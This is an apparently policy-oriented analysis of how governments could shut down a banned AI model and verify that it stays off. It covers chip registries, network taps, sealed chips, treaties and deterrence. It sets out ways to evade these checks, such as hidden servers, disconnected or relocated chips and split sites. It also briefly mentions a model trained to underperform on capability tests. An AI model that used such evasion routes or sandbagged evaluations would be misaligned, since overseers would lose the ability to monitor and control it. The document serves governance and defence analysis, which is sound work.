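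The best-known worldwide estimate comes from the EU Tax Observatory, a research laboratory. Alstadsæter, Godar and colleagues (2023), in *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024*, put the fall in offshore tax evasion at a factor of about three in less than ten years. People still hold about as much wealth offshore as before, relative to the world economy, but they hide much less of it. The calculation starts with Danes who had sent money to their own foreign accounts. In about 30% of cases the foreign bank had filed no report. If owners evade tax on 90% of such unreported wealth, the rate that used to apply to offshore wealth generally, then:

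untaxed share = 0.30 × 0.90 = 27%

That compares with about 90% before. Other assumptions about how much people evade give results between 15% and 37%, so the fall is large in every case. However, all three figures extend a Danish reporting rate to the whole world, and Denmark has an unusually capable tax office. Boas, Collin and colleagues found in *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?* that the exchange covered between 38% and 93% of offshore wealth in the countries with the most detailed data.

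Parrinello cites research in which strict enforcement by a haven raised the amount of money that owners brought home by up to 73%, while weak enforcement had no effect. Some owners also moved money into assets that banks do not report. About 9% of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016 went into British property.

### Listing by the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and publishes two lists of countries that fall short of them. Countries on the grey list have agreed to fix their shortcomings under monitoring. The blacklist is for countries that are not cooperating, and the FATF asks its members to take measures against them. In February 2021, 19 countries were on the grey list and two, Iran and North Korea, were on the blacklist.

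Grey-listing works because foreign banks and investors see it as a warning, even though it bans no transactions. Checking customers in a listed country costs more, and a bank may decide the business is no longer worth the expense.

For the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, measured the damage with data from 81 countries, mostly emerging and developing ones, between 2000 and 2017. The FATF had grey-listed 28 of them. The difficulty is that a listed country may be losing foreign money for other reasons, such as higher American interest rates or a poor credit rating, and Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 variables that might capture such reasons. They chose among them with lasso, a form of regression that penalises every variable it includes and so drops those that add little. The method had three steps:

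1. Use lasso to find the variables that best predict capital inflows.
2. Use lasso again to find those that best predict grey-listing.
3. Run an ordinary regression of inflows on grey-listing, with both sets of variables as controls.

One study found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP (95% confidence interval: about 4.6% to 10.5%). That estimate covers the three quarters on either side of the announcement. Narrowing the window to one quarter on either side reduced the estimate to 4.8% of GDP.

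*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a later study, found a smaller effect, estimating that inflows fall by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, that is roughly $325–650 million a quarter, compared with $1.9 billion under the IMF study's main estimate. Even the smaller loss would concern a government. The losses fell mainly on emerging economies and on countries more open to trade and foreign capital.

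Lagarda and Verastegui also found that a country recovers only 40–70% of the lost inflows when it leaves the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. This makes the threat of listing more useful than listing itself, because a country can avoid the whole loss only by complying before it is listed.

Both studies measure the cost of blacklisting to the country, and neither shows that money laundering fell. A government could respond by passing the required laws without enforcing them. The cost also depends on how much a country has to lose, and Iran and North Korea had less to lose because they were already largely cut off from Western finance.

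### Ransomware groups that come back

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for restoring them. Attackers can work from anywhere with an internet connection, so they can choose a country that will not extradite them. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens, and gangs based there commonly avoid Russian victims, which gives local police little reason to act.

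LockBit was the largest of these groups in 2023. According to Trend Micro, its core members supplied the software and took 20% of each ransom, while partners called affiliates carried out the attacks and kept the rest. SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) reports more than 2,500 victims and $500 million in ransoms between 2020 and 2024.

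In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and police from other countries took over LockBit's systems. They seized the group's source code and 28 servers in three countries. They then used LockBit's own website to expose nearly 200 affiliates and to show that the group had kept stolen data it had promised to delete. Police arrested suspects in Poland and Ukraine and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts.

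LockBit had servers running again about four days after the announcement, according to TechTarget, but its business recovered much less. Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs* counted 154 claimed victims between the relaunch and mid-May, compared with 268 in the same period of 2023. At least 48 of the 154 were repeats of older attacks, leaving at most 106 new victims, about 40% of the 2023 figure.

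LockBit remained active after the police operation. American Banker's *Bank ransomware threat LockBit appears to be on the decline* reports that the group claimed 526 victims in 2024, more than any other gang, although some of those attacks came before the operation. On 22 August 2026, the tracking site RansomLook's *Lockbit5* page showed 18 posts in the previous 30 days for the group's latest version. Intel 471 had recorded about 89 claims per 30 days in the seven weeks before the operation. The two trackers may count differently, but the comparison suggests that LockBit now operates at about a fifth of its former level.

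The operation badly damaged LockBit but did not reduce ransomware as a whole, because other gangs have more than replaced its attacks. Palmer (2026), in *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy*, reports almost 3,000 attacks between July and September 2026, led by the groups The Gentlemen and Qilin. At 18 a month, LockBit would account for less than 2% of them.

Gangs are also adapting to takedowns. *Microsoft Warns DeadLock Can Survive Server Takedowns* (Ticong, 2026) describes a group that communicates with its victims through decentralised services, so it can keep extorting them after police seize its servers.

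Police have had more success against people than against servers, but mainly outside the havens, since criminals who stay in Russia avoid the risk of arrest. French authorities had a LockBit developer arrested while he was on holiday, according to Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues*. *Ransomware : coup de filet contre les anciens de Conti* (Marchive, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Ukrainian police arrested four people whom they link to the defunct gang Conti.

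### Why some havens gave way

Outsiders can put pressure on a haven only if they control something it needs, called a chokepoint. Swiss banks needed access to American finance every day, but a ransomware gang needs very little that a foreign government can withhold, since it collects payment in cryptocurrency and can replace its servers cheaply.

The effectiveness of a chokepoint also depends on how many states control it. The United States could threaten UBS without needing other countries to agree. If several countries had offered equally good access to dollars, the bank might have moved its business to whichever one scrutinized it least.

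Detection also has to take little effort. Tax offices achieved little when they had to investigate one suspect at a time, and much more once banks reported every account. Banks already know their customers, and their reports spare tax offices most of the work. But reporting is weaker when the reporter and the customer are the same person. In leaked records from a bank on the Isle of Man, customers from participating countries held 81% of their wealth in accounts that the bank did not have to report itself. Funds, trust companies and similar firms had to report them instead, and customers controlled some of those firms.

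Finally, a haven closes only if its government values access to foreign markets more than the business it shelters. The Swiss government gave up secrecy for foreign customers to save its largest bank. It kept secrecy for customers at home, which did not harm its access abroad. By 2024 Russia was already under heavy sanctions over its war in Ukraine, so Western governments had little left to threaten it with over ransomware.

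| Case | Does the haven need a chokepoint? | Who controls it? | Is detection cheap? | Does the haven value access more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss bank secrecy | Yes, American finance | The United States | Yes, once banks had to report | Yes |
| Ransomware in Russia | Hardly | Nobody | Attacks are obvious, attackers are not | No |
| Banned model with millions of users, in a small state | Yes: chips, cloud services and customers | A few states | Yes | Usually |
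| One hidden copy | Hardly | Nobody | No | Yes, but the government may not know of the copy |
| Great power's own copy | Only partly | Often the great power itself | Rarely | Probably not |

### Closing a haven for AI models

An AI service with millions of users resembles Swiss banking in most respects, because it is exposed to outside pressure. The service needs thousands of advanced chips, and the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands control essential steps in making them. If it rents its computing power, the cloud company can cut it off. Customers also have to be able to find it easily, which means regulators can too.

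A chip embargo works more slowly than a financial cutoff, though. A bank that loses access to dollars is in trouble within days, but chips keep working after the exporter stops selling them. Suppose a host has 2,000 servers and a fifth of them wear out each year. A year after an embargo it would still have 1,600, and by then the banned model might have lost most of its lead over legal ones. The threat of an embargo should therefore work best on a country that wants to keep expanding its data centres. Cloud companies and foreign markets can shut out a host much faster, and are the closest counterparts to the customers and trading partners UBS feared losing.

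Nussbaum's proposal to make technology companies check their customers would work well for banned AI models, because a few large cloud companies could look for them much as banks look for foreign account holders. Judging by the Isle of Man records, it would probably fail when a host owned its servers, because the host would be reporting on itself.

Closing a haven could take too long even when every condition is met. The Justice Department got the first client names from UBS about eight months after it began demanding them in court, but automatic exchange of account data between countries did not start until 2017. Tax offices could wait, because a hidden fortune is still taxable years later. A banned model may do most of its damage in the first year, so governments would need the threat and the reporting system ready before they issued a shutdown order.

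A single hidden copy of a model is more like LockBit. It needs only one rented or bought server, and whoever runs it can keep spare copies elsewhere. The government of the country where it runs may gain nothing from it and may not know it exists. Threatening that government can still help by giving it a reason to search. In the earlier example, sanctions would cost a small state $500 million a year. If there were a 1% chance each year that foreign investigators would find a copy there and trigger those sanctions, the state should be willing to spend up to $5 million a year on searches that would remove that risk. That would pay for a small police unit, which might well miss one server.

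Police could also attack a host's reputation, as they did LockBit's. A host that rents out a banned model needs its customers to believe that it will protect their identities. If police infiltrated the service and published its customers' names, they could frighten many away, even if the host restored the model within days. This would not work against a host that used the model only for its own attacks.

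Partial success is also worth less against a hidden copy of a model. Cutting the untaxed share of offshore wealth from 90% to 27% recovers most of the lost tax, and cutting LockBit to a fifth of its former activity spares most of its would-be victims. Similar results would not be enough against a model that could do its damage with only one user.

A great power that shelters a model for security reasons fits neither pattern. The United States forced other countries to open their banks but never joined the Common Reporting Standard. *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (Godar and Vergara, 2026) notes that the United States sends other countries only limited information in return for what it receives, and that its banks do not have to identify the people behind accounts held by companies. About 44% of Latin Americans' offshore wealth is in the United States. No government has been able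 to pressure the United States the way it pressured Switzerland, because the United States controls the chokepoint.

The same would be true of an American military that kept a banned model, since the United States also controls much of the chip supply. China depends more on foreign technology, but it has its own models, many chips and an economy that would be costly for other countries to cut off. Either government would be protecting what it saw as its security rather than a source of fees, so it might accept economic losses that would make a small state give in.

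Experience with tax havens shows that countries can act without waiting for a great power to join them. More than 100 countries exchange account data without the United States, and tax evasion has still fallen sharply. But some deposits moved from tax havens to the United States after the exchanges began. A great power that exempted itself from a shutdown could likewise attract companies that want to keep running the banned model, unless it limited the exemption to its own agencies.

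## How outsiders could check that a model is off

Banks could tell tax offices who owned each account, but nobody keeps such a record of who is running an AI model. A government that says it has shut one down therefore needs some other way to convince the rest. It could try to prove any of three claims:

- it has deleted every copy of the model;
- it is not running the model at scale, meaning on thousands of chips;
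- it is not running the model at all.

### Why nobody can prove deletion

Inspectors can check that one machine no longer holds a model's weights. *Memory Wipes*, a paper on a test by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, describes how to do this without trusting the machine's owner. The inspectors send the machine a starting number, from which it computes enough values to fill its memory. They then ask for the values at random locations and allow about a millisecond for each answer, which is too little time to recompute it. If the answers are correct and on time, the machine must have stored the values, which leaves almost no room for anything else. Amodo Design estimates that this would take 43 minutes for a tray of Nvidia's GB200 chips, or more than 24 hours if the wipe included the tray's disks.

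The wipe has to cover all the connected machines at once, because otherwise the owner could move the weights from one to another while the inspectors worked. For a whole country, that would mean every disk and portable drive, including those the inspectors don't know about. Even a complete account of the known copies cannot rule out an unknown one. An honest government might not know about it either, just as American officials did not know about the forgotten smallpox vials.

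Proving that nobody is running the model is a little easier, since running it takes chips and electricity. A large service needs thousands of chips, which come from a few factories and together draw megawatts of power, but a single server needs very little of either. The United Nations' *verification of frontier ai* (2025) lists how much computing power there is, where it is and how it is divided between training and running models among the things outsiders could check now or soon. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

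### Counting and locating the chips

The simplest method is to inspect data centres that states have declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this would work. Each state lists its AI chips and their locations in a registry. Inspectors visit, pick some of the listed chips at random and check that they are there. Cameras and guarded exits show whether anyone removes chips between visits.

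The state has to reveal where its data centres are and how many chips they hold, but not what the chips are doing. A chip that inspectors find in its proper place could therefore still be running the banned model. The state could also leave a data centre undeclared. Inspectors could avoid some travel by directing a video tour from abroad, a method that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates as relatively established but relatively invasive.

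A registry works best for new chips, because fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced ones. Existing chips are harder to trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites data from the research group Epoch AI that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic, estimating that the United States and China could together track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Based on Epoch AI's total, the remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips, enough for 38,000 servers.

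A chip can also show roughly where it is by answering signals from computers at known places. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond is at most about 100 kilometres away. The owner reveals only this approximate location. The owner could cheat by extracting the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, then answering from somewhere else. Disconnecting the chip would also hide it, though the missing replies should raise suspicion.

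Nvidia is introducing location checks for cloud companies outside the United States but has given no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not to identify a building. The checks are a response to smuggling. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The new owners of smuggled chips are unlikely to register them.

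### Checking what the chips compute

Inspectors who want to know which model a data centre is running need some record of its work. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a way to check such records without reading them all:

1. Devices called network taps, fitted to the cables, capture the data that enters and leaves the servers.
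2. The owner keeps the data and gives the inspectors only a hash of each piece, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the data.
3. Later the inspectors choose some pieces at random, and the owner loads the originals into an isolated computer system.
4. That system checks the hashes, repeats the computation and reports only an agreed fact, such as whether an approved model produced the answer.

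The inspectors never see the weights or the users' questions. Sampling also keeps the cost down. Checking 30,000 random requests gives a 95% chance of catching the banned model if it handles one request in 10,000, but only a 0.3% chance if it handles one in 10 million.

A mismatch does not prove cheating, because faulty hardware can also change a result. If inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if they excused too many, a cheater could pass off violations as malfunctions. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on how to investigate each mismatch and attribute it to error or malice.

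The taps cover only the machines they are attached to, so guards would have to stop anyone from bringing in other machines or changing the cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler option, which is to monitor only the data centre's connection to the outside world. This could catch a service with outside customers and might also reveal someone sending the weights out. However, a user inside the building could avoid it, and it would not cover undeclared computers.

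Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor every running copy of a model, because inspectors would first have to know about all of them. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights from leaving a data centre, and then watching that data centre closely. This would suit a closed model whose weights had never left a few sites, but it could not help with published weights.

### Searching for undeclared sites

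Outsiders can use satellite images without the cooperation of the suspected state. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level.

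Electricity records could help if the power company shared them. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, but so do chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. An owner could also split a large site into several small ones or generate its own electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state might succeed in hiding a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

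Employees may know which model is running, which images and electricity bills don't reveal. Baker and colleagues therefore include whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence among their six layers of verification. The other three are network taps, security features built into chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Interviews require the inspected state to let its engineers talk to foreigners. The state can defeat both interviews and whistleblower programmes by employing only a few people, all loyal. Suppose each person who knows about a banned model has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that somebody reports it that year is 98% if 200 people know and 6% if three do.

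### A large service and a hidden server

The earlier example of a service for 10 million people needed 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips. Suppose it runs in a country with 140,000 servers of eight AI chips each, or 1.12 million chips, the number Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to China. If the registry lists every server, and inspectors check the work of 300 chosen at random, they have a 99% chance of finding at least one that belongs to the service.

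If the banned model runs on just one server, the same inspection has a 0.2% chance of finding it. To raise that to 95%, the inspectors would have to check 133,000 servers. If the server is missing from the registry, they will not find it this way.

| Method | Service on 2,000 servers | One server |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and registry | Would show that thousands of chips were missing | Eight missing chips could pass for a clerical error |
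| Location checks | Useful if the chips have moved abroad | Easily avoided by disconnecting the server |
| Records and re-running | Very likely to catch it at a monitored site | Only if the server is monitored and busy |
| Network monitoring | Likely to catch it at a monitored site | Not if the user is in the same building |
| Satellites and electricity | May reveal a large site, but not the model | No |
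| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Likely | Possible, and probably the best chance |

The strictest monitoring threshold among the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared is 16 H100s, so a single server with eight would fall below it. Those eight chips together have 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for a trillion-parameter model stored at half a byte per parameter.

Serving a model is also easier to spread across many sites than training one, because each server can answer its own users without exchanging much data with the others. Sixteen sites of 1,000 chips each could support the whole service, and satellites would probably miss all of them. But a public service has to be easy to find, so inspectors could sign up as customers. A ministry that ran thousands of AI agents for its own staff would be harder to catch, since it would have no outside customers and few witnesses,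 and inspectors would depend mostly on counting chips.

### What is ready now

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that, given the political will, chip registries and physical inspections could be ready in less than a year, and jointly monitored exits in less than two years. They estimated two to four years for signal-based location checks. Baker and colleagues thought that whistleblower programmes and interviews needed little preparation, but that states could probably get around the technical layers of verification until researchers had made substantial progress.

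Prototypes now exist for some of the technical layers. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot the firm is building that combines network taps with re-running computations on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development.

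That same month, Astral Codex Ten estimated that the technology for monitoring data centres was one to two years from being ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. A state could accept that in an emergency, but using this method to prove that one model was off would mean switching off thousands of lawful ones. Checks on a shutdown ordered in the next year or so would therefore have to rely largely on chip counts, informants and inspectors posing as customers.

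### Chips that refuse to run a model

The most ambitious proposal would make the chips enforce a shutdown. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that controls what goes in and out. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the secret keys inside and could permanently disable the chip. The second processor could require a licence that expires, and block certain work if nobody renews it.

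A chip could also encrypt a model's weights before they leave it, so that only approved chips can decrypt them, even if someone steals the file. To shut down such a model, the authority would stop renewing its licences. If each licence lasted three months, the last copy would stop within three months, even on a server the inspectors had never found. This method comes closer than any other to proving that nobody is running a model.

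But somebody has to control the licences, and Petrie and colleagues say this could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states acting together. If both the United States and China had to approve a shutdown, either could protect its own model by refusing. If one of them could order it alone, it could switch off the other's hospitals and power grids. The Pentagon would not accept an off switch controlled by an American supplier, and would hardly accept one controlled by Beijing.

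The method also works only for models that have never existed outside such chips, because weights that are already public carry no encryption. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that older chips without the full protections would keep running for years. Scher and Thiergart thought a version fitted beside existing chips would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install, while building the protections into the chips might take three to five years. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be.

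### Classified computers

A defence ministry is unlikely to let foreign inspectors see what its classified computers are doing, because the records of a military AI model would show what the ministry's analysts were working on. By contrast, inspectors could watch soldiers destroy obsolete chemical weapons without learning much about current operations.

Inspectors might instead stay outside the classified site, count the chips that go in and measure the power supply. This would show only that the state had no more than a certain number of unmonitored chips. A limit of 1,000 chips would allow 125 servers, which could answer 12,500 people at once on the earlier assumptions, probably enough for a large intelligence agency. A limit low enough to prevent serious use of the banned model would also deprive the ministry of its lawful models, so the ministry would be unlikely to agree.

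Petrie and colleagues suggest using their sealed chips to guarantee that a civilian model runs only in known civilian data centres. This could keep a new model out of military hands, but could not take back a copy the military already had. They consider checks on military systems more speculative, partly because a state could swap out the monitored chips in a war. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other sensitive devices.

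A state could let its own legislators or auditors, with security clearances, inspect the classified computers and publish only their conclusion. That might satisfy its citizens and perhaps its allies, but a rival would have little reason to believe the conclusion without intelligence of its own.

### Recognising a model's descendants

Even with full access to a server, inspectors may not recognise a banned model that its host has altered, because its hash will have changed. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, usually changes most weights only slightly, so inspectors can compare its weights one by one with those of the original. Separately trained models show almost no such match. A host could hide the match by reordering the model's internal units, which moves the weights around without changing the model's answers, so the comparison has to allow for reordering.

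A distilled model has its own weights, so inspectors would have to compare its answers with the original's, looking for shared mistakes or odd phrases. Unrelated models can share these too, because they learn from much of the same text. Suppose a test flags 95% of distilled descendants and 2% of unrelated models. If 10 of 1,000 models are descendants, the test will flag 9 or 10 of them and about 20 unrelated models, so about two thirds of the flagged models will be unrelated to the original.

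Cankaya's paper includes two possible rules that would make ancestry easier to handle. Developers would lodge hashes of every version of a model and its training data with an independent body, giving inspectors a record of what each model came from. Data centres would also run only models on an approved list. An altered copy would then be in breach because it was not on the list, and nobody would have to prove where it came from. However, every harmless new model would need approval too.

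The approving body would still have to recognise a dangerous descendant submitted as a new model. It could test for the skill that led to the ban, inside a secure system that confirms the tested model is the one in use. But a developer could train a model to do badly on the test. Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem.

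## What agreements could make a shutdown hold across borders

Inspectors can only check whether a state is keeping a promise it has already made. Whether two rival states would promise to stop a dangerous model, and keep that promise while suspecting each other of cheating, depends mainly on how much each could gain by running it and how dangerous both think it is.

### Two states and one model

Suppose two states, A and B, each hold a copy of the model and must decide whether to stop it or run it. A state that runs it alone gains an advantage worth g over the life of the agreement, and its rival loses the same amount. If both run it, the advantages cancel out. Any running copy exposes both states to an expected harm of x. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

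| | B stops | B runs |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −g − x, g − x |
| A runs | g − x, −g − x | −x, −x |

With g = 3 and x = 5, a state that runs the model alone ends up with −2, so it does better to stop if it expects its rival to stop. But if the rival runs the model, stopping leaves it with −8 and running with −5. This is the stag hunt that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see in the AI race, and its outcome depends on trust. Let t be the probability, in one state's judgement, that the other will stop. Stopping is then worth −(1 − t)(g + x) on average and running is worth tg − x, so stopping is better when:

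t > g / x

In this example, each state has to be more than 60% confident in the other.

With g = 7 and x = 5, running is better whatever the rival does. It yields 2 instead of 0 if the rival stops, and −5 instead of −12 if the rival runs. Both states therefore run the model and end up with −5, although both would prefer 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone will not solve it. Suppose an agreement adds a penalty F, and c is the chance that somebody detects a violation. A state that trusts its rival to stop will stop too if:

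c × F > g − x

Here g − x is 2. If inspectors would catch half of violations, the penalty must exceed 4. If they would catch one in a hundred, which may be realistic for a single hidden server, the penalty must exceed 200, or 40 times the harm that led to the ban.

With an expected penalty just above 2, stopping also requires almost complete trust. If a violator is penalized even when its rival is cheating too, stopping is the better choice when t > (g − cF) / x. An expected penalty of 4 then lowers the trust needed to 60%, and one above 7 makes stopping the better choice whatever the rival does.

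A shared belief in the danger can replace some of this enforcement. If both states thought x was 8, neither would want to run the model alone, even without a penalty. But if A puts the harm at 8 and B puts it at 4, B would gain 3 by running the model alone. A can foresee this and will run its own copy as well, because it prefers −8 to −15. Evidence therefore helps most when it persuades the less worried government, and each unit it adds to that government's estimate of x reduces the expected penalty needed by one unit.

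The game assumes that a second copy adds no danger. If two copies did twice the harm of one, then with g = 3 and x = 5, a state whose rival was running the model would lose 10 by running it too and only 8 by staying out. Neither state would need to trust the other. Twice the harm may be realistic for a model whose harm grows with its use, but not for one that could cause a disaster by escaping once.

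States may not need an outside body to punish a violation, since each can respond by restarting its own copy of the model. Suppose that a state running its copy alone gains 7 units a month at its rival's expense, and that running the model in either state harms both by 5 units a month. A violator then gains 2 units a month until its rival notices and restarts, and loses 5 a month afterward. Over a year, the violator comes out ahead only if it can hide the violation for more than about eight and a half months. The threat is credible because restarting cuts the wronged state's loss from 12 units a month to 5. But restarting would also end the shutdown and leave both states exposed to the harm they had agreed to prevent.

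### Raising the cost of running the model

Several proposals work mainly by increasing the penalty or the chance of detection. *International governance of civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes an international organisation that would certify states rather than companies. The organisation would check whether each state's AI rules met a common standard. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified states, and could stop selling AI chips to those states. The design borrows from the bodies that oversee civil aviation and shipping, and from the FATF. If the standard included a duty to disable banned models, a state that sheltered one could lose its certificate and part of its trade.

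This threat would be strongest against a small state that depends on trade. It would be much less convincing against a great power, because few governments would stop buying Chinese or American goods over one model in one ministry. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a state could keep a military copy without losing its certificate.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. The coalition would also prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The public would keep access to current, safe applications.

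Limits on training do not stop anyone from running a model that has already been trained, so the treaty would need a separate duty to withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous. The treaty's inspections would make that duty easier to enforce, because members would already be monitoring one another's chips. The restriction on research could also help by preventing advances that make hidden copies easier to keep, such as ways to run large models with less computing power.

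Proposals for international agreements to restrict AI are recent. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, based partly on the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Belfield's proposal for a "Secure Chips Agreement", which would apply the non-proliferation model to the most advanced AI chips. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

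Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. In terms of the game, at least one of the two governments that would have to lead the agreement puts g too high or x too low. Better inspections would increase trust but would not persuade a government to sign if it thought the model was safe and its rival was about to fall behind.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang rely on deterrence instead of agreement in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state that seeks sole dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with strikes on its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state could make the same threat against a rival that kept a banned model running.

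Sabotage that only switched off the model would be a poor deterrent, because the owner would end up no worse off than if it had obeyed. Let s be the chance that sabotage succeeds before the model does any good or harm, and D the further damage it causes. With g = 7 and x = 5, a state that expects its rival to stop gets this from running the model:

(1 − s) × 2 − s × D

To deter the state, D has to exceed 2 if s is 50% and 18 if s is 10%. Saboteurs would therefore have to destroy something valuable, such as the chips, and the owner might treat that as an act of war. A large training project is hard to hide and slow to rebuild, so threatening to sabotage one has some deterrent effect. But the owner of a finished model can restore it from a backup on another server within hours, so saboteurs would risk a war for only a short interruption.

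### Making it easier to stop

Reducing what a state gains by keeping a banned model running may be safer than raising the penalty. A coalition could do this by offering access to an approved substitute to every state that shuts the model down. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty includes a similar bargain, in which states that forgo nuclear weapons receive help with peaceful nuclear technology.

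If the substitute gives both states a share m of the banned model's advantage, g falls to g(1 − m). The figures below start from g = 7 and x = 5 and assume no penalty.

| Share of the advantage the substitute provides | Remaining g | Trust needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | No amount is enough |
| 30% | 4.9 | 98% |
| 50% | 3.5 | 70% |
| 80% | 1.4 | 28% |

A mediocre substitute can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but the states can cooperate with little trust only if the substitute is good.

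Countries without a leading developer have the most to gain from this arrangement. After the June suspension, Canada's prime minister complained about dependence on one model, which the arrangement could reduce. But if the substitute ran in American data centres, Washington could withdraw it as quickly as it stopped Fable 5. If the coalition handed out the weights instead, nobody could recall them should the substitute also prove dangerous. The supplier could promise six months' notice of any withdrawal, except where a joint body confirmed a danger. That might satisfy Canada, but neither the United States nor China would run its military on a model the other supplied.

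If states adapted the duty to extradite or prosecute to models, they could add a joint panel to hear any government that refused to disable one. The procedure might work like this:

1. The requesting state sends the model's digital fingerprint and its evidence, and confirms that it has stopped its own copies.
2. The requested state suspends the model within a day.
3. Within two weeks it either disables the model permanently or gives the panel its reasons for refusing.
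4. If the panel accepts the reasons, the state confines the model to an isolated network and the panel reviews the case every six months.
5. If the panel rejects them, the other members may impose penalties that they agreed on in advance.

Governments that want some say over American bans are the most likely to support such a duty, because it would oblige the United States to show its evidence. The duty's practical value would depend on how prepared those governments were. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries on their ability to cooperate across borders, using criteria that include whether a country has signed an arrangement on AI regulation with another, has taken part in joint investigations since 2024, and has issued rulings against foreign AI providers. A government that had done none of these would probably struggle to suspend a model within a day.

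The panel would have the least power over the states whose copies mattered most. Senegal eventually put Hissène Habré on trial after the International Court of Justice ruled against it. But when the same court ruled in 1986 that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua, Washington rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution that called for compliance. A great power could treat the panel the same way. Under the duty, it would still have to refuse in public, which might be awkward if it was asking others to give up the model.

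### The smallest useful coalition

A coalition needs only the states that control what a host depends on. American companies design most of the leading AI chips. Taiwan manufactures them with Dutch machines, and South Korea supplies much of their memory. The largest cloud companies and the leading developers of closed models are American, while the strongest open-weight models come from China.

| Model to stop | Smallest useful coalition | What may keep running |
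|---|---|---|
| Closed model that a US company offers as a service | The United States | Classified and stolen copies |
| Closed model from a French company | France and the United States | The same |
| Mass service in a small state | The United States, plus Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea for a lasting chip embargo | Small copies, and the service itself until its chips wear out |
| Leading Chinese open-weight model | China and the United States | Copies on private servers |
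| Copies that the US and Chinese governments keep for themselves | China and the United States | Any copy they hide from each other |
| One hidden server | Nearly every state | Whatever the police miss |

The United States appears in every row, so an agreement without it could do little more than withdraw models from the members' own markets. China is essential when the model is Chinese or when the Chinese government has a copy. It also has enough chips to run a model for large numbers of users in the rest of the world.

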